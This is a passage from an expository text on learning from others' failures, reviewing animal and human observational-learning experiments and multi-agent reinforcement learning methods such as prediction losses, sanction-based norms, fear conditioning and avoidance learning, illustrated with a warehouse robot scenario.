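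Monkeys chose correctly 33 per cent of the time after their own errors and 67 per cent of the time after seeing another monkey's error. The corresponding figures were 51 and 78 per cent for twelve people who did a similar task with coins and patterned cards while listening to stories. All six monkeys and eleven of the twelve people did better after another's error than after their own, and the twelfth person did equally well in both cases.

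These scores mix the effect of the outcome with any general tendency to switch objects. A learner that always switched would score high after errors and low after successes. The table converts the scores into how often the learner again picked the object from the first encounter. The last column gives the effect of the outcome itself, in percentage points.

| Who chose first | Same object after success | Same object after error | Difference |
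|---|---|---|---|
| The monkey itself | 70% | 67% | 3 |
| Another monkey | 54% | 33% | 21 |
| The person themselves | 68% | 49% | 19 |
| Another person | 73% | 22% | 51 |

After choosing an object themselves, monkeys chose it again about two times in three whether or not it had held a sweet, so they learned almost nothing from one trial of their own. Monfardini and colleagues attribute this to *choice-induced preference*, which means liking something more because one has chosen it. An observer has made no choice, so the outcome influences it more. Monkeys are also drawn to novelty, which helps them after they see another's error because it leads them to the object that nobody has touched.

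The benefit lasted in a second experiment with the same six monkeys. Monfardini, Hadj-Bouziane and Meunier (2014), in *Model-Observer Similarity, Error Modeling and Social Learning in Rhesus Macaques*, counted errors over ten attempts at each pair. Monkeys made 32 per cent fewer errors on pairs where they had first seen another monkey fail than on pairs they learned alone, and 18 per cent fewer where they had seen it succeed. A person who behaved like a monkey and ate any sweet she found was about as helpful. But when a person drew the monkey's attention to an object and left the sweets uneaten, showing an error led to 53 per cent more errors. This person appeared in only three sessions per monkey, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

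*Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition* (Ferrucci, Nougaret and Genovesio, 2019) casts doubt on Monfardini and colleagues' conclusion that monkeys need to see a demonstrator as similar to themselves. Three macaques each did 60 sessions with a computer that selected objects on a touchscreen and 60 with a human demonstrator. After seeing each choice once, they scored 63 to 75 per cent with the computer and 71 to 86 per cent with the human. All three did better after observed errors than after observed successes, and the difference was reliable in two of them. Ferrucci and colleagues suggest that learning depends on a clear link between choice and outcome.

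In this experiment, however, the observing monkey received the reward when the human or computer chose correctly, so the observer, not the demonstrator, went without after an error. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how learning is affected by who chooses than by who bears the loss. It also shows that watching is not generally better than choosing, since the monkeys scored 80 to 92 per cent after making the first choices themselves, higher than after watching either demonstrator.

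Studies of people have similar findings. Witt, Palminteri and Wu cite a study of heart surgeons, who learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from colleagues' failures than from colleagues' successes. In their own experiment, many participants gave good outcomes more weight than bad ones when learning alone, even where this hurt their performance. When they learned from others, this bias appeared only where it was useful.

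### Wild birds and bitter almonds

Caged monkeys have little to do but watch each other, so wild animals may be a better test of social learning in nature. In *Social transmission in the wild can reduce predation pressure on novel prey*, Hämäläinen, Hoppitt and colleagues (2021) tested wild blue tits and great tits in an English wood. At each of three sites they put out two feeders with almond flakes of different colours, and soaked one colour in a bitter chemical. They switched the feeders' positions daily so the birds had to learn the colour, not the place. Electronic tags recorded the visits of 191 birds. They repeated the test with three pairs of colours, and each time visits to the bitter almonds fell below 10 per cent within eight days.

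Birds could have managed this by tasting the almonds themselves. To find out whether they also learned from one another, the researchers needed to know what each bird had seen, which nobody could record. They estimated it from how often birds fed together when only plain almonds were available. If $a_{ij}$ is the strength of the association between birds $i$ and $j$, and $N_j(t)$ is the number of visits bird $j$ has made to the bitter almonds before time $t$, then the number of those visits that bird $i$ should have seen is

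$$O_i(t) = \sum_j N_j(t)\,a_{ij}.$$

A companion with an association of 0.2 that has made ten such visits adds two to the total.

With all three pairs of colours, birds that had probably seen more visits to the bitter almonds were less likely to choose them, after allowing for their own experience. A model based on the actual associations between birds fitted this pattern better than one in which every bird was equally likely to see every other. Seeing others eat good almonds had a weaker and less consistent effect. Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest that a bird with a bitter almond is easier to notice than one eating a good almond, because it shakes its head and wipes its beak. But crowding at the good feeder could also have sent birds to the bitter one.

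The researchers then made the bitter blue almonds palatable. Within nine days, birds were visiting both colours equally often, and the order in which they returned to the blue ones again followed which birds they associated with. The best model estimated that 68 per cent of them returned after seeing an adult do so, with a 95 per cent interval from 52 to 80 per cent. There was no sign that they followed juveniles, although juveniles outnumbered adults. Social learning therefore helped end the avoidance as well as start it.

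### What people will pay to avoid a threat

*Observational threat learning* is learning from another's reaction that something is dangerous. Mueller, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans*, tested whether it changes what people do when avoiding danger has a downside. In an online experiment, 89 people watched videos of a man in headphones looking at a picture of a yellow or blue doorbell. He winced at an unpleasant sound in four of the six showings of one colour, but never for the other.

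The next day, participants put on headphones themselves, and the instructions warned them that they might hear an unpleasant sound, although none was ever played. They rated how dangerous various doorbells seemed, with reminder videos in between, and then had to cross a grid of tiles by clicking from one to the next. A fence with two doors blocked the way. The door with the threatening bell was on the shorter route, and using the other door took at least one extra click.

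On the first of 20 trials, 46 people took the longer, safe route and 28 took the shorter one. Another 14 tried both doors, and one person clicked on the fence. The more a person's discomfort at the threatening bell had risen, the more likely they were to avoid it. People used the threatening door more often when the whole journey was longer.

Mueller and colleagues also report that people took more steps when they avoided the threat. This adds little, because the layout made that route one step longer and the average difference was only about 1.1 steps. The choice of door is better evidence, but the study had no comparison group that hadn't seen the videos, so it isn't clear how many people would have taken the longer route anyway. Avoiding the threat also took only one extra click. Thirteen people never used the threatening door and so never discovered that it was harmless, a problem covered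 further in the discussion of testing.

### Why poor designs taught people so little

In all these experiments the learner chose between two things, so a bad result for one was a reason to pick the other. The virtual arrowhead experiment had far more options. Nakawake and Kobayashi asked 120 students to design arrowheads on a computer by setting the length, width and thickness, each from 1 to 100, and picking a shape and a colour. Each design earned a score of up to 1,000, with a little random noise. The experiment ran for three seasons of 30 hunts each, and the best design changed between seasons.

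From the second season on, two groups of 40 could look at four other hunters' arrowheads before every third hunt. These were copies of the student's own last design with one measurement changed. One group saw only changes that raised the score, the other saw only changes that lowered it, and the students knew which kind they were seeing. The third group worked alone throughout. These were the average scores:

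| Season | Worked alone | Saw better designs | Saw worse designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no designs shown) | 543 | 600 | 613 |
| 2 | 626 | 822 | 638 |
| 3 | 639 | 797 | 627 |

Seeing better designs raised scores by 2.13 standard deviations in season 2 and 1.19 in season 3, compared with working alone. For worse designs, the differences were 0.12 and −0.08. With 40 people in each group, the margin of error on these two figures is about 0.44 either way, so seeing worse designs could still have helped modestly. But the group that saw worse designs had scored highest in season 1, before it saw any, and then lost its lead.

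Nakawake and Kobayashi could rule out some explanations. Students shown worse designs looked at them for as long as the other group looked at better ones, so they had not ignored them. They rated the worse designs' usefulness at 4.7 out of 7, compared with 6.5 for better designs. Their scores were no more spread out than those of students who worked alone, so it did not seem that some had used the worse designs well while others copied them.

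They offer three explanations. People may be born with a bias towards copying, looking at others' designs may have distracted students from experimenting, or bad designs may simply be harder to use. The data give little support to the first, because students who copied worse designs should then have scored below those who worked alone, and on average they hardly did. Distraction fits better, because the group did well in the first few hunts after designs appeared and then fell behind, but the experiment did not measure effort.

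Simple arithmetic supports the third explanation. Suppose a student's arrowhead is 50 units long, and an otherwise identical one that is 60 units long scores lower. If scores fall off equally on either side of the best length, the best length is below 55, but the student still doesn't know how much to change the arrowhead. Shortening it to 40 helps only if the best length is below 45, and if the best length is 52, the student should make it slightly longer. If the longer arrowhead had scored higher, the student could have copied it. Bad examples also become less useful as the student improves, because near the best length a large change in either direction lowers the score.

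Nakawake and Kobayashi's simulations show the same pattern. Simulated learners that changed each measurement in the opposite direction to the other hunters did better than lone learners, but only for about the first ten hunts of season 2. They did better again in season 3, so the information was useful in principle. But people had a harder task, because the simulated learners always saw one change to each of the three measurements and had no shapes or colours to consider. There was also less to gain from bad examples than from good ones.

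Bad examples may teach more when shown with good ones. Nakawake and Kobayashi describe an experiment in which three-year-olds were better at learning to use a tool after seeing both a failed and a successful attempt than after seeing only the success. Children who saw only the failure did no better than chance. To test whether the number of options explains the difference between the arrowhead experiment and the others, researchers would need to show the same people failures in tasks with two options and in tasks with many.

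### The flycatcher dispute

It is less clear whether animals reject the choices of others that seem to be doing badly. Pied flycatchers are migratory birds that reach northern Europe after the resident great tits have started nesting. In the standard experiment, researchers put a circle, for example, around the entrance of a tits' nest box and a triangle on an empty box beside it, as if the tits had preferred circles. They then offer arriving flycatchers two empty boxes nearby, one with each symbol. Studies in Finland and Latvia reported that flycatchers copied the apparent choice of tits with many eggs and rejected that of tits with few.

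Slagsvold and Wiebe (2021), in *No evidence that nest site choice in Pied Flycatchers is mediated by…*, ran a similar experiment over four breeding seasons in Norway. Flycatchers settled at 54 of 96 sites, choosing the tits' symbol 24 times and the other symbol 30 times. The tits they copied averaged 7.3 eggs or chicks when the flycatchers started building, and those they did not copy averaged 8.0. This is the reverse of the prediction, though the difference could be due to chance. Allowing for sampling error, the copied tits could have had at most about 0.2 more eggs or chicks on average.

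Slagsvold and Wiebe also doubt that flycatchers can count the eggs. In 264 hours of filming at tits' nests, only three flycatchers, all male, went inside. Going in is risky because great tits sometimes kill flycatchers that enter their nests, and an incubating female was inside about two-thirds of the time. Tits also often cover their eggs during the laying period. Slagsvold and Wiebe checked 213 nests in that period and saw no eggs in half of them, and the number of visible eggs did not predict the final clutch size.

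*Conceptual preferences can be transmitted via selective social information use* (2022) presents newer evidence from Finland. This time the symbols on the flycatchers' boxes had a different shape from the tits' symbol, so the flycatchers could copy only its size, large or small. Of 103 females that chose after the tits had begun laying, 44 chose the same size as the tits' symbol and 59 chose the other size. Copying depended on how many eggs the tits had, how many were visible, and the flycatcher's age and body size. Large females nearly always rejected the tits' preference.

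How flycatchers responded to small clutches depended on whether the eggs were visible. According to the published model, an older female of average size would copy tits with nine visible eggs about 75 per cent of the time and tits with three about half the time. If the eggs were completely covered, the same female would copy tits with three eggs 82 per cent of the time and those with nine only 5 per cent. The number of eggs therefore had its largest effect when the flycatcher could not see them. The birds may have looked earlier or relied on some other sign, but the result is hard to reconcile with a rule based on counting eggs.

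More obvious signs of nest failure may have influenced some flycatchers. Tolvanen, Seppänen and colleagues (2018), in *Interspecific information on predation risk affects nest site choice*, built two imitation tit nests at each site and made one look raided by a predator, using weasel or marten droppings and broken eggshell. Flycatchers then chose the symbol of the undisturbed nest 62 times out of 111, which is not clearly different from chance. Among young females that decided within three days, 18 of 23 chose it. The researchers had expected fast deciders to use the information, but they analysed young and old females separately only after seeing a difference between them, so this result needs repeating.

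Other studies suggest that flycatchers do use symbols when following other birds. Jaakkonen, Kari and Forsman (2013), in *Flycatchers Copy Conspecifics in Nest-Site Selection*, found that about 60 per cent of collared flycatchers, a related species, preferred the symbol that their own kind seemed to have chosen. *Nest site preference depends on the relative density of conspecifics and heterospecifics* reports that Dutch pied flycatchers followed whichever species was in the majority. A bird could do either without judging how well the others are doing. The claim that flycatchers reject the choices of unsuccessful tits remains unproven. Filming the nests at the Finnish sites would be a good test.

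### What this means for a designer

A learner needs to see outcomes as well as actions. In the warehouse, that means recording each crash together with the turn that led to it, in a form the new robot can use. A small clutch of covered eggs and a robot in the repair bay an hour after a crash are both poor signals of failure.

Selbing and Olsson's participants learned less from demonstrators they believed to be poor. An engineer who deletes the tenth robot's records because it is a bad robot makes the same mistake. The robot's turns may not be worth copying, but its crashes are still informative. The crashes would be more informative if the robot sometimes took the detour, since a robot that only takes the ramp provides no information about the detour.

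Failures are most useful when there are few alternatives, as at a junction with two routes. If the robot has to set its speed, grip and turning angle together, a log of bad settings will help much less, and the designer should include some better settings too. The monkeys' difficulty with their own errors doesn't necessarily carry over to machines. The update rule above doesn't favor the robot's own choices, so a robot that uses it should learn as much from its own crash as from another's.

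## Learning hazards while sharing a world with other agents

A robot that uses the update rule from the shock experiments lowers its value for the ramp whenever it sees another robot crash there. In standard reinforcement learning, the learner updates its policy only on its own rewards, so if the new robot sees a crash from the junction and receives no reward, its policy does not change.

### Why watching alone teaches nothing

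Ndousse and colleagues, in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a short calculation. It concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that most increases expected reward. For an episode of $T$ steps, that direction is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t,$$

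where $R_t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that come after step $t$. Each term takes an action the learner performed and makes it more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. If every reward in the episode is zero, every $R_t$ is zero too, and the policy stays as it was.

In one example, a learner must pick up a key, open a door and walk through it to a goal, and it is rewarded only for reaching the goal. An expert opens the door while the learner watches. A learner making random moves would hardly ever open the door itself, so watching the expert should help, but if the learner gets no reward in that episode, the gradient is zero.

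Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, fails a little later. Its estimates start as small random numbers, so at first an observed event affects them. After enough unrewarded steps, they are all zero. Zero is then also the correct estimate for the open door, so the network's estimates need not depend on the door.

Some reward during the episode would not help much. If the new robot delivers a bin while another robot crashes nearby, the gradient is no longer zero, but it reinforces the actions the new robot took to deliver the bin.

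Ordinary reinforcement learners can still learn by trial and error that following another agent earns reward. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which an agent with no special machinery learned to use a teacher's behaviour because their rewards were correlated. According to Ndousse and colleagues, the learners in that experiment outperformed solitary ones only when the expert had information hidden from the learners. The drawback for hazards is that the learner has to follow bad demonstrators into harm before it learns not to follow them.

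### Predicting what happens next

Ndousse and colleagues gave the learner's network a second task. Besides choosing actions, it had to predict the next picture of its surroundings, $\hat{s}_{t+1}$, from the current picture and the action it was taking. The added loss is the average error:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left| s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1} \right|.$$

The policy and the predictions share the layers that process the image, so a bad prediction changes layers the policy uses. A door that opens unexpectedly causes a large error, which produces a gradient even if no agent receives a reward. The network also has to predict where other agents will move, so it learns to model their behaviour without labels showing which shapes are agents.

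This loss does not force the learner to copy another agent. If following that agent brings low rewards, the learner can learn to stop. But the learner can't learn from prediction alone which outcomes are good or bad. A network could predict perfectly that a robot on the ramp will end up in the racking, and the policy would not learn to avoid the ramp until something connected the racking with low reward.

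### Goal Cycle

In experiments that they presented in 2021, Ndousse and colleagues tested the prediction loss in a game called Goal Cycle. A 13-by-13 grid held three identical goal tiles, which agents had to visit repeatedly in a hidden order. The first tile an agent reached always gave +1. After that, the next tile in the order gave +1 and a wrong one gave −1.5. Three tiles allow two possible orders, so a learner that guessed its second tile could expect

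$$0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 1.5 = -0.25.$$

A learner that could not use what it found out did best to stop after one tile.

Two experts shared the grid with each learner. They had learned the game under a small penalty that the researchers gradually raised. Each agent's colour also showed how well it was doing, turning from red towards blue as its running score rose. The score went up with every reward, decayed slowly and dropped to zero after any penalty. In the warehouse, the equivalent would be a lamp on each robot that brightens with every delivery and dims after a crash.

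There were five training runs of each kind:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Alone, predicting the next picture | Every run stopped after one tile |
| With experts, no added loss | Every run stopped after one tile |
| With experts, reproducing the current picture | 4 of 5 runs beat the experts |
| With experts, predicting the next picture | Most runs beat the experts, and scores were higher still |
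| With imperfect experts, predicting the next picture | Better than training alone, but only 1 of 5 runs beat the experts |

The third row suggests that some of the benefit came from better processing of pictures, because a network can reproduce the current picture without modeling movement. Results also varied a lot, with some learners reaching the experts' level and others learning nothing.

The learners that beat the experts did so by waiting while an expert tried the tiles and incurred the penalties, then following once the order was clear. They had learned to let others take the penalties, but this does not show that they treated those penalties as negative information. A learner could have ignored the expert's mistakes and waited until the expert was blue.

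One learner that always trained with experts became worse at playing the game alone after about 500,000 episodes, because it waited for the experts instead of exploring for itself. Ndousse and colleagues copied this learner at about that point and had the copy train alone in three-quarters of its episodes. The copy kept its ability to play alone and ended up better at it than agents that had always trained alone.

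The social learners also kept watching other agents in new settings. Four tiles can be visited in six possible orders, and the original experts scored far below zero because they kept using the wrong one. The social learners followed new experts and did better. Behavioural clones of the original experts did worse than those experts in all three new settings.

None of the agents in these experiments was harmful. The closest case was a maze test in which two randomly moving agents joined the experts, and the learners still did better than the alternatives. But random movements carry no information, so the learners only had to ignore them. An agent that knew the order of the tiles and deliberately visited them in reverse order would have been a harder test. All the agents had the same reward function, and Ndousse and colleagues leave experts with different goals to future work.

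The colours made the learner's task much easier, because it did not have to work out which agents were doing well. A misleading agent that could turn itself blue would attract followers. An honest signal could also mislead if the agent giving it had different aims from the learner. For example, the cleaning robot with tracks would light up after every trip down the ramp, because the trip is a success for that robot.

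### An open world where watching did not help

*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, a later paper by Ye, Tao and Jaques, who also worked on Goal Cycle, tests the prediction loss in a much larger game. The game, Multi-Agent Craftax, is a simplified relative of Minecraft in which agents gather food and materials, make tools and fight off zombies. Each of the 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe, is worth +1.

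They trained experts first, put them in a world with a new learner and then trained only the learner. For comparison, another learner shared a world with experts it could not see. Those invisible experts still left tools lying around, so any difference between the two learners had to come from watching. A third learner could see the experts for only the first 50 steps of each episode. The experts averaged 15.84 achievements per episode, and the learners averaged:

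| What the learner could see | No added loss | With prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 15.44 | not reported |
| Experts for the first 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| Experts throughout | 14.44 | 15.44 |

Ye and colleagues combined these figures in a *cultural transmission score*,

$$CT = \frac{1}{E}\left(\frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}}}{2} - A_{\text{solo}}\right),$$

where $E$ is the experts' average and the three $A$ terms are the learner's averages when it saw the experts throughout, for 50 steps and not at all. The score was −0.056 ± 0.083 without the prediction loss and −0.010 ± 0.080 with it. Neither differs clearly from zero, so watching brought no measurable gain.

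However, learners had very little to gain from watching the experts, because a learner that could not see them already scored 15.44, just 0.4 below them. If watching had raised a learner exactly to the experts' level in both conditions, the transmission score would have been $0.4/15.84$, or about 0.025, well within the margin of error. The experiment could have detected only learners that far outscored the experts. The score also does not measure how quickly a learner improved. The result is therefore weak evidence that agents cannot learn from experts in such a world, and better evidence that they did not need to in this game.

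Ye and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the agents drifted apart. Each agent saw only a small area around itself, and could learn about others from the prediction loss only while they were in view. When the researchers gave agents a bonus for staying close, they stayed closer, but their rewards from the game fell. Staying near another agent left less time for exploring and gathering, and the agents learned skills from each other too slowly to make up for that.

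The explanation is plausible, but the penalties in Goal Cycle may matter just as much. Learners there did not come to rely on experts when wrong tiles carried no penalty, and in Craftax a learner could find out most things alone with little penalty. Craftax probably didn't lack visible signs of success, since agents could see the health and possessions of any other agent in view.

In Craftax, an agent that walks into lava dies and disappears from the other agents' view. A learner might see a companion approach the lava and vanish, which shows the danger less clearly than a visible crash would. The experiments did not measure whether learners avoided lava after seeing this.

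In another version, an agent earned +1 for attacking another, and the victim lost 0.5. Agents spent less time in view of one another and completed fewer achievements. Every agent had the same reason to attack, so the learner had no safe companions to tell apart from dangerous ones. Being wary of every agent may have been the right response, and it also reduced what each agent could see of the others.

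Language-model agents can also do poorly even when they can watch others. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), groups of them played a bandit task. When the number of options was practically unlimited, agents that could watch others discovered fewer for themselves. The researchers tried reserving half of each agent's text allowance for making its choice. In a separate test, they hid the other agents' results 15 per cent of the time and required the agent to pick an untried option. Neither change made the social learners reliably better than solo learners given the same treatment. Waiting for others works only if somebody else explores. The experts in Goal Cycle always did, but if every robot at the junction waits for another to test the ramp, none will learn whether it is dry.

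### Punishment for eating the wrong berry

Some hazards do their damage so late that even the victim cannot tell what caused it. Seeing others come to harm is then little help, but another agent can penalise the behaviour straight away. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), built a world where this happens. Each time, eight agents drawn from a population of 12 spent 1,000 steps collecting berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. An agent that ate the one poisonous colour began earning only 1 point per berry 100 steps later, after it had eaten many other berries.

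Agents could also fire a beam at each other, which took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. The researchers compared three versions. The first had no rules, and firing only lost the shooter points. The second had one rule, which marked agents for eating the poisonous berry. Other agents saw a marked agent in a different colour, but it could not see its own mark. Hitting a marked agent earned the shooter 15 points and removed the mark. The third version added a second rule that marked agents for eating one particular harmless berry.

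Agents learned to avoid the poison only when their group had rules. Either set of rules worked, because a loss of 35 points soon after eating is much easier to connect with a berry than lower earnings 100 steps later. Groups with rules also earned more in total, even though each correct punishment took a net 20 points from the group.

The pointless second rule improved results further for a while. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods. In the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, groups with both rules earned more than groups with only one. The differences in the fourth and fifth periods remained statistically significant after correction for ten comparisons.

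The benefit came from practice at punishing. An agent has to learn to spot, chase and hit a marked agent, and this skill is the same whichever forbidden berry that agent ate. Having two forbidden berries led to more marked agents early on, so agents became good at punishing sooner. Punishment then followed violations quickly and reliably, which made it easier for each agent to learn which berries to avoid. Late in training, agents trained with two forbidden berries ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents trained with one.

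Differences between populations support this account, though unevenly. Among the 15 populations with one rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). Among the 15 with two rules, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could be due to chance. The researchers also tested agents individually in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent. Those trained with two rules were quicker to punish and more reluctant to eat the poison, so the effect did not depend on having punishers nearby.

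In an earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) report another advantage. Some populations with one rule relapsed into shooting unmarked agents, which lost the group 55 points each time, while populations with two rules did not. The harmless rule also tended to help more in larger groups, with more kinds of berry and with slower poison, but none of these trends was steady. Among groups of six to ten agents, for instance, the benefit was largest with eight.

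The agents did not have to know why a berry was forbidden. This helped them learn to avoid the poisonous berry, but they learned to avoid the harmless one in the same way. Avoiding the harmless berry did them little harm because 22 other colours were available. If the researchers had marked agents for eating any nutritious berry, the same process would have taught them to go hungry, and a rival able to impose penalties could exploit it. The researchers chose the rules and supplied the reward for punishing, so the experiment doesn't show how a group would work out which berry to forbid.

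*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* removes part of that assumption. Its agents learn what is forbidden from a shared public record of who punished whom and in what circumstances, rather than from a list they are given. Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict what the group will disapprove of, and has a built-in motive to punish as the group does. In two tasks that required cooperation, groups of these agents earned more per agent. A new robot could use a similar log of alarm tones to learn what the other robots object to before they object to anything it does. But the method strengthens whatever pattern of punishment arises early in training, and does not guarantee that this pattern matches real harm.

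### Fear conditioning for artificial agents

Designers can also give a learner examples of behaviour that leads to harm and penalise it for similar behaviour. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) models this on how young animals learn fears from their parents. The simulated agent had to reach a goal along a pavement. Stepping into the street ended the episode with a reward of zero, the same as running out of time, so an ordinary learner had no reason to avoid the street.

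The researchers recorded 38 three-step sequences in which the agent moved towards the street and 38 in which it moved elsewhere. They trained a network with an external memory to tell the two kinds apart. As the learner moved, the network compared the learner's last three views with the stored examples and estimated the probability that it was behaving dangerously. When that probability exceeded a set threshold, the learner received a penalty proportional to it.

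The table shows the averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes each. An episode could last at most 150 steps.

| Penalty | Steps per episode | Reward from the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115.1 | 0 |
| For a single dangerous-looking view, no threshold | 60.8 | 0.000 |
| For a dangerous sequence, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 0.001 |
| For a dangerous sequence, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 0.000 |
| For a dangerous sequence, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 0.001 |

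Agents with low and middle thresholds lasted 14 to 20 steps longer than those without a penalty, while agents with the highest threshold lasted slightly fewer steps. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a high threshold helps agents find the goal more often, but the task rewards are all close to zero and hardly differ. A method that started from a ready-made optimal policy scored 0.77. The fear-conditioned agents mostly survived without reaching the goal. An agent that stood still in a safe spot for 150 steps would have had the best possible episode length.

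The second row shows that a badly designed penalty can make an agent behave worse. That agent, based on an earlier method, received a penalty at every step, averaging about half a point. It could stop the penalties only by ending the episode, so it learned to walk into the street sooner. Similarly, a warehouse robot that loses points for every second it can see the ramp might learn to crash quickly.

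Although the method draws on social learning, no other agent was present. The researchers made the examples themselves and fixed the learner's trust in them at 1, the maximum. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to learning from a companion. Here the learner receives a recording of what a demonstrator observed, together with a number $v$ for how well it turned out, negative for a bad outcome. It does not need the demonstrator's actions, policy or rewards. In theory, each moment $t$ of a recording that ends at time $T$ has the value

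$$V(o_t) = k\,\gamma^{\,T-t}\,v,$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at that moment and $k$, between 0 and 1, is trust. For a crash with $v = -1$, full trust and $\gamma = 0.9$, the final moment is worth −1 and a moment ten steps earlier about −0.35. In practice a network learns to recognise dangerous sequences and does not calculate these values one by one. Sanchez and colleagues report that agents with this training survive longer, and they extend the method to good examples in a car-racing game.

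They again set $k$ to 1 and leave lower values to future work. Lower trust would weaken a bad source's lessons, but because $k$ cannot be negative, the learner could never do what SCALE can and treat a source's warning as a sign of safety. To guard against false lessons, Sanchez and colleagues keep the borrowed penalty smaller than the largest reward from the task, so that real experience outweighs the penalty when the two conflict. But a learner that stays away because of a false warning never gains that experience, like the people who never tried the threatening door.

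### Judging another's outcome by one's own rewards

A learner might recognize that a crash is bad without being penalized by others or given a score for the recording. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), each agent learns a model of its own rewards, then applies it to what it sees happen to others. This is meant to encourage cooperation by giving agents a stake in how others fare. In three games that required volunteering, contributing or restraint, the agents learned to cooperate without seeing each other's rewards, including in cases where ordinary independent learners failed.

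The same model could help a learner avoid hazards. When another robot hit the racking, the new robot could estimate how many points it would have lost in that position and lower its value for the ramp accordingly. This would partly deal with demonstrators with different aims. The new robot would give no credit to a cleaning robot's arrival at the oil, because no bin reached a packing station.

Robots that have never crashed most need to learn how bad a crash is, but they have no data to learn it from. A designer would have to supply some examples, perhaps from a simulator. Differences between robots' bodies would also mislead the model. If a robot with tracks carried a bin safely down a ramp, a wheeled learner would score the trip as a success, although its own wheels would slip.

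## Training an agent to keep away from bad demonstrations

Suppose the designer has only a log of where the tenth robot went during its shifts, with no rewards, crash reports or motor commands. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (Venuto, Boussioux and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to train on such a log, called avoidance learning. The learner earns reward for doing its task and for spending its time in different places from the bad demonstrator.

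*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) uses the same term for a setting with no demonstrator. The agent learns from its own bad experiences and permanently rules out any action that leads to one. It has to encounter each hazard itself, whereas Venuto and colleagues want the learner to benefit from another agent's encounters.

### The avoidance objective

Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the learner's occupancy of state $s$ and $d_e(s)$ the demonstrator's. The learner maximises

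$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi \,\|\, d_e).$$

The KL divergence here is the average of $\ln\big(d_\pi(s)/d_e(s)\big)$ over the learner's time. Behavioural cloning minimises a KL divergence, whereas this learner tries to make one large by spending more time where the demonstrator seldom went. If the demonstrator splits its time equally between the ramp and the detour, and the learner spends 10 per cent on the ramp and 90 per cent on the detour, the divergence is 0.37. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the divergence counts relative to the task reward.

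Venuto and colleagues present this as a relaxed form of a distance-constrained problem. But the designer chooses $\beta$ by hand, so the learner isn't guaranteed to end up any particular distance from the demonstrator.

### The algorithm step by step

The method builds on *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

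1. The designer records the demonstrator's states. In the grid tests, this took 100 trajectories.
2. A program estimates the demonstrator's occupancy. It can simply average the trajectories, or it can train a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a network that generates new examples resembling its training data, and average 10,000 samples from that.
3. The learner acts with its current policy, and the program estimates the learner's occupancy in the same way.
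4. The program estimates the *advantage* of each action the learner took, meaning how much better it turned out than the policy's average in that state.
5. It adds $\beta$ times the KL divergence to every advantage.
6. PPO makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The process then returns to step 3.

There is a problem with step 5. If the program adds the same number $c$ to every advantage, the effect on the policy gradient in each state averages out to

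$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, c\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = c\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The number tells the learner how far it is from the demonstrator overall, but not which of its actions took it further away. To steer the policy, the program would have to give each visited state its own bonus, $\beta \ln\big(d_\pi(s)/d_e(s)\big)$. The published pseudocode writes the occupancies as functions of $s$, so the experiments may have done this. If they used a single number, any gains must have come largely from something else, such as the tuning of $\beta$.

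### A bonus for unfamiliar views

A robot with a camera may not know its position, and the same spot looks different from every angle. For such cases, Venuto and colleagues replace occupancy with a measure of how familiar an image is. They train a *PixelCNN*, a network that assigns a probability to an image, on what the demonstrator saw. Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability it gives image $x$, and $\rho'(x)$ the probability it would give after training on $x$ once more. One more viewing changes the probability of a familiar image very little, so the difference in logarithms,

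$$PG(x) = \ln \rho'(x) - \ln \rho(x),$$

is small for familiar images and large for strange ones. The program treats a negative difference as zero, then converts it into a *pseudocount*, an estimate of how often the demonstrator saw something like $x$, and from that into a bonus:

$$\hat N(x) = \frac{1}{\exp\!\big(c\,PG(x)/\sqrt{n}\big) - 1}, \qquad r_+(x) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\hat N(x)}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of images in the training sequence and $c$ is a constant. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that worked best, an image with a pseudocount of 10,000 gives the learner a reward of 0.001, and an image with a pseudocount of 100 gives a reward of 0.01.

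This version gives each step its own bonus, which avoids the problem with step 5 and helps when the task rarely gives any reward. The formula comes from work on exploration, where the count covers the learner's own visits and the bonus shrinks as a place becomes familiar. Here the count covers the demonstrator's visits, so the bonus never shrinks. At 0.01 a step, a learner could earn a full point by spending 100 steps somewhere unfamiliar to the demonstrator, as much as it could get for completing the task. The weight must therefore be small enough that completing the task is still worthwhile.

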